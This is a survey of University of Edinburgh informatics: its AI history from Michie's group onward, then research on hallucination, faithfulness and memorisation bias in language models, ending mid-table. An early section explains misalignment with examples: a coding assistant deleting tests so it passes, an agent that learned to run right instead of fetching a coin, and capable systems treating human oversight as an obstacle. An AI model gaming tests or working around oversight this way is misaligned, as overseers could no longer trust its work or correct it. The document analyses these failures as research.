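# University of Edinburgh informatics research on trustworthy language models and autonomous systems

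## The School of Informatics, its history in AI, and the terms used here

The School of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh, in Scotland, teaches and researches computer science, artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science. AI research there goes back to 1963. Some of the School's researchers now study why language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state false things, and whether people can believe the explanations that AI systems give for their decisions. Others study how robots, self-driving cars and software agents can act safely around people and each other. The relevance of this work to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on whether a system that fails is merely unreliable or is competently pursuing the wrong aim.

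### From Michie's group to the School

Donald Michie, then Reader in Surgical Science, set up a small AI research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square in 1963. He had joined Max Newman's code-breaking group at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and had come to believe that people could build machines able to think and learn, according to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*, by Jim Howe, a later head of the AI department. In *Our AI legacy*, the university counts Michie's group as Europe's first in the field.

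In 1966 the group grew into a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. The Science Research Council, then the main state funder of British science, supported it with a large grant to Michie and two arrivals from Cambridge, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory. Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* describes serious disputes over what AI research was and what it should be for, and worsening relations among the founders. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970 and Longuet-Higgins for Sussex in 1974.

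The best-known product of those years was Freddy, a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts and that now stands in the National Museum of Scotland. Ambler, Barrow and colleagues described the system in *A Versatile System for Computer-Controlled Assembly* (1975). An overhead camera identified parts in the heap by matching their outlines to stored models, and the arm then assembled them by feel into objects such as a toy car. For each new task, people spent an hour or two showing Freddy the parts and a day or two programming the movements, which was quick for the time. Freddy could recognise the parts itself, but people had to work out how to assemble them.

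In 1973 the Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He accepted the value of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but dismissed the general-purpose robotics that was supposed to connect them. His central objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program chooses among b actions at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. Ten actions over twenty steps give 10^20, so a search method that works on a toy problem may be useless on a real one. After the report, the British government withdrew support for AI at most universities. Edinburgh was one of the few places where the field survived, though it continued on a smaller scale until the government's Alvey programme provided new funding in 1983.

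It is harder to say how much of the damage at Edinburgh came from the Lighthill report. Howe's history ends the first of its four periods with the report. Williams attributes the break-up to quarrels among the founders and doesn't mention Lighthill. The two causes overlapped in time, and both are consistent with the outcome in 1974, when the University created a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer and put Michie's work in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit.

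Meltzer came to AI from automated reasoning, the search for proofs by computer. He set up a Metamathematics Unit in the mid-1960s and became founding editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1970. Robert Kowalski, who worked in that unit, helped develop the idea that a set of logical statements can serve as a program, which led to the language Prolog. Alan Bundy, who joined in 1971, later developed proof planning. The computer first outlines a proof using common patterns of argument, each with conditions for when it is likely to work, and then fills in the detailed steps.

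In computer science, Robin Milner's group built a proof assistant called LCF and designed the programming language ML to control it. LCF's method of guarding against error is still in use. Only a small core of the program can create an object of the type "theorem", and only by applying accepted rules of inference. A mistake elsewhere in the software may prevent a proof but cannot produce a false theorem, and nobody has an equivalent safeguard for a language model's statements about the world.

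Milner also wanted a science of information broader than computer science, and the University of Edinburgh credits that vision with inspiring the School. In 1998 Michael Fourman led the merger of the Department of Artificial Intelligence, the Department of Computer Science, the Centre for Cognitive Science and two smaller institutes into a Division of Informatics, later renamed a School. Williams recounts that its staff worked at four sites until the Informatics Forum opened in 2008.

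### The School in late 2026

Helen Hastie, a professor of human-robot interaction, heads the School, according to an August 2026 organisation chart (University of Edinburgh, 2026). She came from Heriot-Watt University, also in Edinburgh, to succeed Jane Hillston in 2023. The School had 673 staff in June 2026, or about 364 full-time equivalents, according to its staff figures (University of Edinburgh, 2026). They belong to six research institutes, four of which matter most here.

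The work on language models takes place in the Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation. The University of Edinburgh's *Staff* lists include Mirella Lapata, Ivan Titov, Shay Cohen and Pasquale Minervini under the Institute. Lapata is also interim co-director, with Hillston, of the University's Generative AI Laboratory, according to the University's *Profiles*. In November 2026 the School announced in its *Latest news* that Jonathan May, another language researcher, would join on a Turing AI Global Fellowship.

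The Institute for Machine Learning, formerly the Institute for Adaptive and Neural Computation, studies learning in both machines and brains. Its director in November 2024 was Douglas Armstrong (University of Edinburgh, *About us*, 2024). The institutes overlap, and researchers in the other three also do a good deal of machine learning.

Some research on software agents takes place in the Artificial Intelligence and its Applications Institute, whose topics include theorem proving and decision-making by several agents at once. The University of Edinburgh's *Research Areas* lists Paul Jackson there as "Director of Institute", along with Michael Rovatsos, who works on the governance and safety of AI. Robotics belongs to the Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour. Mohan Sridharan was its director in late 2025, according to the University of Edinburgh's *People*. Subramanian Ramamoorthy,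 usually called Ram, works there on robots that must make decisions under uncertainty, and Craig Innes works there on simulation and testing. Ramamoorthy also directs the Centre for AI for Assistive Autonomy.

Stefano Albrecht, who for years led much of Edinburgh's research on agents that learn alongside other agents, was not on the School-wide *Staff* list in October 2026.

### Learning from reward, and Michie's "ultra-strong" criterion

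Michie's early learning machine shows how an agent can learn from reward. Michie lacked easy access to a computer, so he built a noughts-and-crosses player out of about 304 matchboxes, according to the encyclopedia article *Donald Michie*. Each box stood for one board position and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. To play, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. After the game, the operator changed the number of beads in every box used, depending on the result.

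Suppose a box holds two beads for each of three moves, so that each move has a one-in-three chance. After a win, Michie's rule was to put the drawn bead back with three more of the same colour, which gives the winning move five beads out of nine, or a 56 per cent chance. After a loss, the operator kept the bead, which leaves the losing move one bead out of five, or 20 per cent. Over hundreds of games, beads for good moves come to outnumber those for bad ones, though nobody has specified which moves are good.

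Modern reinforcement learning has the same structure. An agent observes a state, picks an action according to its policy (a rule that gives each action a probability in each state), and receives a reward, which is a number set by the designer. Training adjusts the policy towards whatever behaviour raises the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A neural network replaces the matchboxes because a car or a robot meets far more situations than anyone could list.

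A player made of matchboxes gets better at noughts and crosses, but people can learn little about the game from its beads. Michie's *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988) later addressed this shortcoming by distinguishing three grades of learning. A system meets the weak criterion if it uses data to improve its performance on later data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion also requires that people can understand those symbols and use them to improve their own performance. This last criterion requires AI to be intelligible, and it is unusually testable because the evidence is how well people perform afterwards, not whether they find the explanation satisfying.

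Thirty years later Stephen Muggleton, a former doctoral student of Michie's at Edinburgh, and colleagues tested the criterion in an experiment. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) they gave people examples of an unfamiliar relation and the short logical rule that a program had learned for it. The participants could not work out the relation from the examples alone, but they could apply the machine's rule correctly. Some machine-learned rules can therefore teach people things they would struggle to find for themselves. But in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that a learned rule could also make people worse at a simple game, which they linked to the mental effort of applying it.

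Michie's criterion also does not address whether an explanation accurately describes the system. When the learned system is a short logical rule, people can be shown the rule itself. A neural network has no such rule to show, so an explanation of its decision has to be produced separately, and it might teach people something useful and still be wrong about what the network did.

### How a language model produces text

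A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains a very large number of weights, numbers that training has set and that stay fixed while the model runs. Given some text, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic involving the weights. The intermediate results are the activations, and they differ for every input. The last layer gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, which the model converts into a probability:

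pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In a simplified example, the text is "The Informatics Forum opened in" and the only possible next tokens are 2008, 2009 and 1998, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. A program that samples from them will write a false date, 2009 or 1998, nearly three times in ten, and the sentence will read as smoothly as the true one.

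Training on large amounts of text adjusts a model's weights so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Developers then usually train the model further, often with rewards based on people's ratings of its answers or on automatic checks. The weights store what the model has learned about the world, while the user's input affects the output through the activations. Researchers can therefore try to change a model's behaviour by retraining the weights or by editing the activations during a run, which leaves the weights unchanged.

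### Hallucination, faithfulness, factuality, robustness and alignment

*Faithfulness* in a summary means agreement with the source text, and *factuality* means agreement with the world. Suppose a newspaper article misprints the opening year of the Informatics Forum as 2018 instead of 2008. A language model's summary that repeats the error is faithful but not factual, and one that gives the correct year is the reverse. *Hallucination* can mean output that the source text does not support, which would include the correct year here, or output that is false about the world, which would include the misprinted one. A percentage of "hallucinated" summaries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sense the researchers used.

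An explanation, by contrast, is faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision. If a program rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the applicant's income is low.

*Robustness* means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. A pedestrian detector that works in both sunshine and rain is robust to weather.

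The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds alignment research, gives a workable definition of *alignment* in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*: an aligned system does what people intend, causes no unintended damage and "remains under human oversight and control". For example, an aligned coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests fixes the program without changing the tests, and stops when told to.

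### Unreliable systems and misaligned ones

A coding assistant could fail at that job by attempting the repair and getting it wrong, which would make it unreliable. It could also delete the tests so that none fail, because its training rewarded passing tests and never penalised removing them. That assistant would be misaligned, meaning that it skilfully does something nobody wanted.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a clear example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which in training was the same as getting the coin.

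The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using several of them. If three systems err independently, each 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote errs with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³, or 2.8 per cent. But three copies of the agent that runs right will all run right, so voting doesn't help. Greater skill makes the unreliable assistant safer, since it makes fewer mistakes. However, an assistant that aims to remove obstacles to a good test score becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding them, because at the extreme those obstacles include human oversight.

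Researchers can rarely tell from a single bad output which kind of failure caused it. A model that invents a date may have had poor information, or it may have learned to invent answers because raters unintentionally rewarded confidence over admissions of ignorance. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to vary the conditions and see whether the errors follow no pattern or keep serving the same aim, or look inside the model at what produced the answer. Even then, the distinction can be unclear, because a model's "aim" is partly shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour, and that pattern may appear in one setting but not in another.

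## Summaries that state things the source does not

When a language model invents something in a summary, it is relatively easy to catch because the summary can be compared with the source text. Researchers who study summaries usually count content that the source does not support as hallucination, even when it is true. Much of the early evidence came from XSum, a dataset that Edinburgh researchers built for a different purpose.

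### The missing first sentence

In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), all then at Edinburgh, wanted a test that a program could not pass by copying. On the news datasets of the time, a program that returned the opening sentences of each article scored very well. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which began with a sentence that summed up the story. They removed that sentence and used it as the target summary. The program had to summarise the rest of the article, 431 words on average, in about 23 words. About 36 per cent of the words in the target summaries do not appear in their articles, compared with 17 per cent in a comparable dataset from CNN.

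XSum removes the opening sentence of each news article and uses it as the target summary. That sentence often gives a full name, a date or a death toll that later paragraphs don't repeat, so the summary often contains facts that are no longer in the article. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted how often this happens with numbers and dates. About 55 per cent of XSum summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16 per cent of those in the test set contain one that also appears in the article.

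Training on such pairs teaches a model to guess. For each word of the target, the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that word. Suppose the target mentions 2016 and the article gives no year. A model that gives "2016" a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3 on that word, and one that gives it 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.7. Leaving the year out does not reduce the loss. Over some 200,000 examples, the model learns to include specific-looking details whether or not the article supplies them. Its developers wanted accurate summaries, but the loss measures how well the model predicts the words of a BBC introduction.

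### Two kinds of hallucination

Narayan had moved to Google Research by 2019, and the first large study of the problem came from there. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 XSum test articles, each with summaries by four different systems and the BBC's own one-sentence summary. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked any words that the article did not support, and classed them as *intrinsic* or *extrinsic* hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the source, while extrinsic ones add material that a reader could not infer from it.

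One of their examples contains both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. The article reports that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith has won his party's vote to stand for mayor of London and hopes to attract supporters of UKIP, a rival party. One system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". Calling Goldsmith UKIP's leader is an intrinsic error, because the article mentions the party but he does not lead it. The election result is also an intrinsic error, because the article describes a mayoral race and a victory, but the victory was only in the party's vote. "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article. It probably came from other stories, as UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage. The BBC's sentence dated the election to 2016, which is also an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not mention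 the date, although it is true.

The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of error, counting a word only if all three annotators marked it. The last column combines the faithful summaries with those that were unfaithful but true.

| Summary written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
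| The XSum team's own model | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer first trained on general text | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

By this count, the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations about as often as the systems' did, but the journalists knew the facts. Maynez and colleagues presumed the BBC sentences to be true, whereas more than 90 per cent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. The models had learned to add details as a reporter would, but had no reporting to base them on. Systems made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as journalists did, so the dataset can't be the only cause of those errors, and the models must also have misread their articles.

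Maynez and colleagues argued that if models hallucinate in one-sentence summaries, they must also do so in longer ones, which are harder to write. They are probably right, but the rates they found do not generalise. Few datasets have reference summaries with so many facts missing from the source text, and earlier studies cited by Zhao and colleagues had found factual errors in 25 to 30 per cent of summaries.

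### Why the usual score missed it

For years researchers had graded summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "Insurance tax will rise to 9.5 per cent on Sunday", a summary that repeats it but changes 9.5 to 6 still matches nine of the ten words and scores 90 per cent. "Policyholders face a bigger levy this weekend" is accurate but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

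XSum makes this worse because its reference summaries contain facts that the articles lack. If a model hallucinates the year "2016" and it matches the reference, the model's score rises even though the year isn't in the article. When Maynez and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness, the rank correlation was at most 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering.

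Entailment did better, with a correlation of 0.43. This method uses a classifier, trained on pairs of sentences, to estimate whether someone who accepts the article should also accept the summary, and it ignores the reference. The team also tried generating questions from each summary and checking whether the article gave the same answers, but the correlation was only 0.04. For example, one hallucinated summary about a collapsed coal mine led to the question of what type of mine had collapsed. The article contained the correct answer but did not support the rest of the summary.

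An entailment score is easy to inflate, since any sentence copied from the article passes, but it can still help choose between summaries. When the team used it to pick one of the four systems' outputs for each article, 31.5 per cent of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9 per cent for the best single system. The ROUGE-1 score, which counts single-word matches with a reference summary, fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

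### Checking numbers and reweighting the training data

Zhao, Cohen and Webber, all at Edinburgh, also chose among candidate summaries, but they focused on quantities because readers rarely notice a wrong number unless it is wildly off. To train their program, HERMAN, they labelled the quantities in each XSum summary "verified". They then made a false copy of the summary by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the article, such as one date with another, and labelled the replacement "unverified". A neural network learned to predict these labels from the article and the summary. When a summarisation system produces several candidate summaries, HERMAN scores each one, and the one with the best-supported quantities is chosen.

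HERMAN correctly distinguished true copies from false ones 80 per cent of the time on the test set. With BART, the strongest of the three summarisation systems, its choices raised ROUGE-1 precision (the share of the summary's words that are in the reference) from 41.5 to 43.5, but lowered recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the summary) from 49.6 to 47.9. Picking BART's shortest candidate gave a precision of 47.0 and a better overall score than HERMAN's choices, though HERMAN had the better overall score with the two weaker systems.

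ROUGE measures this poorly, so Zhao and colleagues asked three volunteers to compare 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them. Chance alone would give a result at least that good about 18 per cent of the time, so the test is only weak evidence. In one success, HERMAN replaced "more than 1,500" cuts in savings rates with the article's "more than 1,000". In one failure, it selected a summary that gave a three-year-old crash victim's age as six.

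HERMAN's design has two weaknesses. It can only choose from the summaries the system produces, and in 21 trials at least two volunteers thought both summaries equally unfaithful. Its training labels are also unreliable, because they mark every quantity in a BBC sentence as verified, including the many that the article never mentions. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) later traced part of the problem to how poorly summarisation models represent the numbers in their input.

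A more direct remedy is to change what the model learns from. Qiu, Ziser and colleagues, from Edinburgh and Cambridge, did this for languages with few training examples in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (2023). The usual approach is to train a model to summarise in one language, then transfer the skill to another. The team found that models trained on another language before seeing English examples scored 32.1 on ROUGE-1, against 24.0 for models trained on English alone. But the share of names and other entities in their summaries that did not appear in the article rose from 17 to 41 per cent.

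To measure faithfulness outside English, where checkers barely existed, they scored XSum summaries with four English checkers and averaged the results. They machine-translated the most and least faithful examples into six languages and trained a classifier in each to tell the two groups apart. The resulting score, mFACT, had a correlation of 0.45 with human preferences. They then used faithfulness scores as weights in training. In each step, the model's weights θ change as follows:

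θ ← θ − α · (1/m) Σᵢ zᵢ ∇J(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here J is the loss on article xᵢ and summary yᵢ, ∇J is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), m is the number of examples in the batch and α sets the size of the step. The only new term is zᵢ, the example's faithfulness score, between 0 and 1. A summary that scores 0.9 affects the update nine times as much as an equally difficult one that scores 0.1. The model still learns something about style from low-scoring examples, which it could not do if the researchers discarded them.

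Average faithfulness across six languages, as measured by mFACT, rose only from 33.1 to 34.3. Chinese gained most, from 39.6 to 43.2, while French fell from 38.7 to 36.8. Native speakers compared nine pairs of summaries in each language and preferred those made with Qiu and colleagues' weighting in all six, although they agreed with each other only moderately. The gain did not come from copying, since the share of two-word phrases that were not in the article rose from 26 to 35 per cent with the new weighting. This is the more impressive result, because Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) had shown at Amazon, in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, that summaries generally become less accurate as they reword the source more.

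### Planning the summary first

Lapata and colleagues at Google have taken a different approach, in which the model writes a plan before the summary. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022), by Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, the plan is a list of questions and answers. All the authors, including Lapata, gave Google as their affiliation.

Existing datasets have no such plans, so the team generated them from the reference summaries. For a short text about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, a program first produced 18 question-and-answer pairs. One filter removed pairs if answering the question gave a different answer from the one attached. Others removed pairs that did not ask for the new information in a phrase, or that overlapped with better ones. Four pairs were left, including "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?", with the answer "Ford". The team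 then trained the model on the source followed by the plan and the summary, so that it would produce the plan before the summary. Narayan and colleagues reported that its summaries were more factual than those from models without a plan. A person can also read the plan to see what the summary will claim. But because the training plans come from the reference summaries, a dataset like XSum would also teach the model to include hallucinations in its plans.

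*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) ties the plan more closely to the source. Lapata again took part, affiliated with Google DeepMind. The system answers a query from ten retrieved passages and cites the passages it uses. In one version, each passage comes with questions that it can answer, and the model builds its plan by copying some of them. The cited passages answered 98 per cent of the questions in these plans. Planning improved the citations only slightly, as cited passages supported 74.4 per cent of the sentences that cited them, compared with 72.6 per cent without a plan. About a quarter of cited sentences therefore still lacked support. These figures may be too high, because the classifier that graded the citations was trained on the same dataset as the classifier that supplied the training citations.

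Later studies reached different results on whether planning helps. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025), another paper with Lapata, reported that question-based plans made summaries for non-specialists more factually consistent. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), Grenander, Varia and colleagues found no significant benefit. Grenander, an Edinburgh student on an internship at Amazon, and the team trained a small model with 3.8 billion weights to summarise short stories and television episodes. Its summaries mostly followed its plans, but the plans contained hallucinations as often as the summaries did. When the researchers substituted plans written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, faithfulness rose by 6 per cent, though they tested this on only five stories. This suggests that the results differ because a plan helps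 when the model writing it can interpret the source correctly, which a small model may not manage with a long story.

### Long documents and newer models

A common way to summarise a very long document, such as a book, is to divide it into chunks, summarise each one, and merge the summaries repeatedly until one remains. A mistake in an early summary can remain in the final one because the model does not use the original text when merging.

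In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) reintroduced passages from the source when merging summaries of its chunks. They tested this with Llama 3.1 models on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. They selected passages in three ways: with a program trained to extract important sentences, with a search based on the chunk summaries, and by having the model cite passages as it wrote. Citing was the least effective because the models had difficulty doing it accurately.

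The passages helped most when the model saw them alongside the earlier summaries. For one novel, Ou and Lapata split the final summaries into single claims and checked each against the book. With extracted sentences as support, 72.7 per cent of claims were correct, compared with 59.1 per cent for ordinary merging. When the sentences replaced the earlier summaries, only 48.8 per cent were correct. The first two percentages could come from as few as 22 claims per summary, which would make the difference between them three claims.

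That check also casts doubt on the automatic scores. SummaC, a widely used measure based on entailment between sentences, gave the lowest average score across all the novels to the method with the most correct claims. It gave higher scores to the methods that replaced summaries with source text, probably because their output stayed close to the source's wording. Entailment was an improvement on ROUGE, but researchers who relied on it here would have chosen the wrong method.

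The same problem affects the newest of these Edinburgh studies, Du, Saxena and colleagues' *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025). A model first picks out 30 important sentences, then starts afresh and writes the summary from the document and those sentences. The method needs no extra training. On US government reports, it raised the SummaC score of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open model, from 48.0 to 65.7. A second measure, FActScore, splits the summary into single facts and uses another language model to check each one against the document. It rose only from 90.0 to 91.1 per cent, and fell slightly for the larger Qwen3-32B. On meeting transcripts, Qwen3-8B's SummaC score barely changed, while its FActScore rose from 81.6 to 86.3 per cent. The method probably helps, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure used.

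When the Qwen3 models summarised government reports without planning, the reports supported about 90 per cent of the facts in the summaries. For the older Llama 3.1-8B, the figure was 79 per cent. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), which used a different automatic grader, gives 79 to 87 per cent for the same Llama model on Wikipedia text. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

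The figures also look better than they would under the 2020 method, which counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it was. If a summary contains 20 facts and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share of entirely faithful summaries would be higher, but a model that gets nine facts in ten right can still put an error in most of its long summaries.

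### When the added fact is true

Some additions are useful. A journalist who knows that Barack Obama is president may write "President Obama" even if the article never says so, and a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. Maynez and colleagues argued that hallucinations are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. This made little practical difference for the systems they studied, because nearly all the additions were false. It matters more for current models, which store more factual knowledge.

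Whether a summary should include true facts that its source doesn't contain depends on what the reader needs. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that researchers decide this in advance by specifying which reference counts as true and what takes priority when sources conflict. Someone still has to choose the rule, and a user who asks a chatbot for a summary usually hasn't thought about it.

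A model that knows more is also better able to depart from its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that silently correct, weaken or leave out a false or controversial claim in a document, and attributes the behaviour to alignment training. Its annotators mark a summary as faithful only if the claim keeps its original meaning and strength. If the document says that a study "proved" something, the summary must not soften this, even when the claim is false. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement, for example, needs to know what the witness said, including the parts that are wrong. The model could be both faithful and accurate by reporting the claim unchanged and noting separately that it appears to be false.

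## Measuring when a model answers from memory instead of evidence

Anyone with the source text can spot a false detail in a summary, but a correct answer to a question about a document doesn't show whether the model took it from the document or from its training data. To find out, researchers have to change the document so that it supports a different answer from the one in the training data.

### Familiar conclusions

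In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used pairs of short sentences to measure when a model answers from memory instead of evidence. Four of the six authors, including Mark Steedman, were at Edinburgh, and the others were at Google Research and Macquarie University. The model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse does not hold, because a country can have geysers without them being common there.

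The main test set has 1,784 sentence pairs, and the right answer is yes for half of them. Both sentences in each pair name the same two things, so the answer depends only on the phrases that connect them. The team tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, and gave each model four worked examples first.

They suspected an *attestation bias*, a tendency to say yes because the hypothesis is familiar from training. Nobody outside the companies could search the training data, so they asked each model, without any premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premises. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". If the premise becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", the hypothesis is just as familiar but no longer follows, so a model that relies on the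 premise should switch to no.

With these random premises, GPT-3.5 predicted entailment for 41.3 per cent of the hypotheses familiar to it and 18.8 per cent of the rest, a ratio of 2.2. The ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. The researchers inspected the new pairs and found that 9.6 per cent happened to be real entailments, so some of the predictions counted as errors were correct. But these could explain much of the gap only if they were concentrated among the familiar hypotheses.

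The team also tried the opposite change, keeping the entailment but removing the familiarity. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if other names replace India and rice. The table gives recall, the percentage of real entailments that each model classified as entailments.

| Names in the pair | Example premise | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
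| Original | India exports tons of rice | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders | Location X exports tons of food Y | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

All three models did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that models use names as an index to what they have memorized, so the more text about Helsinki a model was trained on, the worse it reasons about an unfamiliar claim involving Helsinki.

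GPT-3.5's recall fell by 37 points when the names were changed, but this overstates its loss of ability. Because half the pairs are entailments, precision (the share of yes answers that were right) and recall together show how often the model answered yes. GPT-3.5 answered yes to about 74 per cent of the original pairs and 40 per cent of those with common names, while its overall accuracy fell only from about 68 to 65 per cent. Changing the names mainly made the model less likely to answer yes, whether or not yes was right, as an attestation bias predicts.

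The harm is clearer when memory and evidence disagree. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model can get this right from memory alone. The reverse inference fails because a company can own a business that it founded, but a model relying on memory may still accept it because Google did buy YouTube. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where this bias gave the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it gave the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. On a second dataset with more varied sentences, PaLM fell only from 87.1 to 83.4, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

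### Rare words and common words

The team also found a *relative frequency bias*, a tendency to answer that the premise entails the hypothesis when the phrase in the premise is rarer than the one in the hypothesis. Although a word's frequency is not part of its meaning, this is often a good rule of thumb, because specific words are usually rarer than general ones and specific claims entail general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs.

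The researchers combined random premises with placeholders to separate this from the attestation bias. An invented example is "Person X lampooned person Y, so person X met person Y". The hypothesis doesn't follow, and no model can have memorized whether X met Y. But "lampooned" is much rarer than "met", so a biased model will tend to answer yes. Using Google's word counts for 1950 to 2019, the team compared pairs whose premise was rarer than the hypothesis with pairs whose premise was more common, leaving out the third of pairs with similar frequencies. When the premise was rarer, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to wrongly answer yes, GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely. The gap was smaller with the original names, which suggests that models fall back on word frequency when they have no relevant memory.

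LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, without later training on instructions or human ratings, so both biases must arise at that first stage. GPT-3.5's further training did not remove them. Telling it to "ignore the veracity of these statements" did not remove them either, though it lowered the rate of false "yes" answers from 41.3 to 39.0 per cent on familiar hypotheses and from 18.8 to 17.6 per cent on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 also did worse on the pairs where either bias gave the wrong answer.

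Companies often use language models to answer questions about their own documents, and McKenna and colleagues give the example of a staff rulebook. Suppose an employee asks whether the company pays for unused holiday, and the rulebook only mentions that staff may carry it over. If many other employers do pay, a model with an attestation bias may say yes. The employee would have no reason to doubt the answer, because the model appears to have consulted the rulebook.

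Removing names from the question reduces the bias, but it also discards information. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) instead makes use of the model's bias toward facts. The model generates alternative versions of the question that involve true facts, and its answers to these serve as extra evidence about the original.

### Separate scores for factuality and faithfulness

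An entailment test isolates one kind of failure, whereas *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) tried to cover many. The Edinburgh-led team, whose partners included the AI company Hugging Face, compared 20 open models on 15 tasks and scored each model separately for factuality and faithfulness.

Six tasks count towards factuality. In three of them, the model answers questions without a supplied text, and one of these focuses on obscure people and things. In the others, the model has to judge whether statements are true or avoid common misconceptions. In the nine faithfulness tasks, the model gets a text or an instruction. These tasks include summarising news, answering questions about a passage, recognising when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and spotting unsupported statements in a dialogue.

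Two of the faithfulness tasks test whether a model follows the prompt when it conflicts with the model's memory. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same type. This creates a knowledge conflict, in which the passage and the model's memory give different answers. If a passage gave 2008 as the year the Informatics Forum opened, the test might change it to 1987 and accept only 1987 as correct. MemoTrap asks the model for a text that differs slightly from one it has memorised, such as a proverb with a different last word.

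A model can rank quite differently on the two scores, as these models with 7 or 13 billion weights show:

| Model | Developed from | Faithfulness | Factuality |
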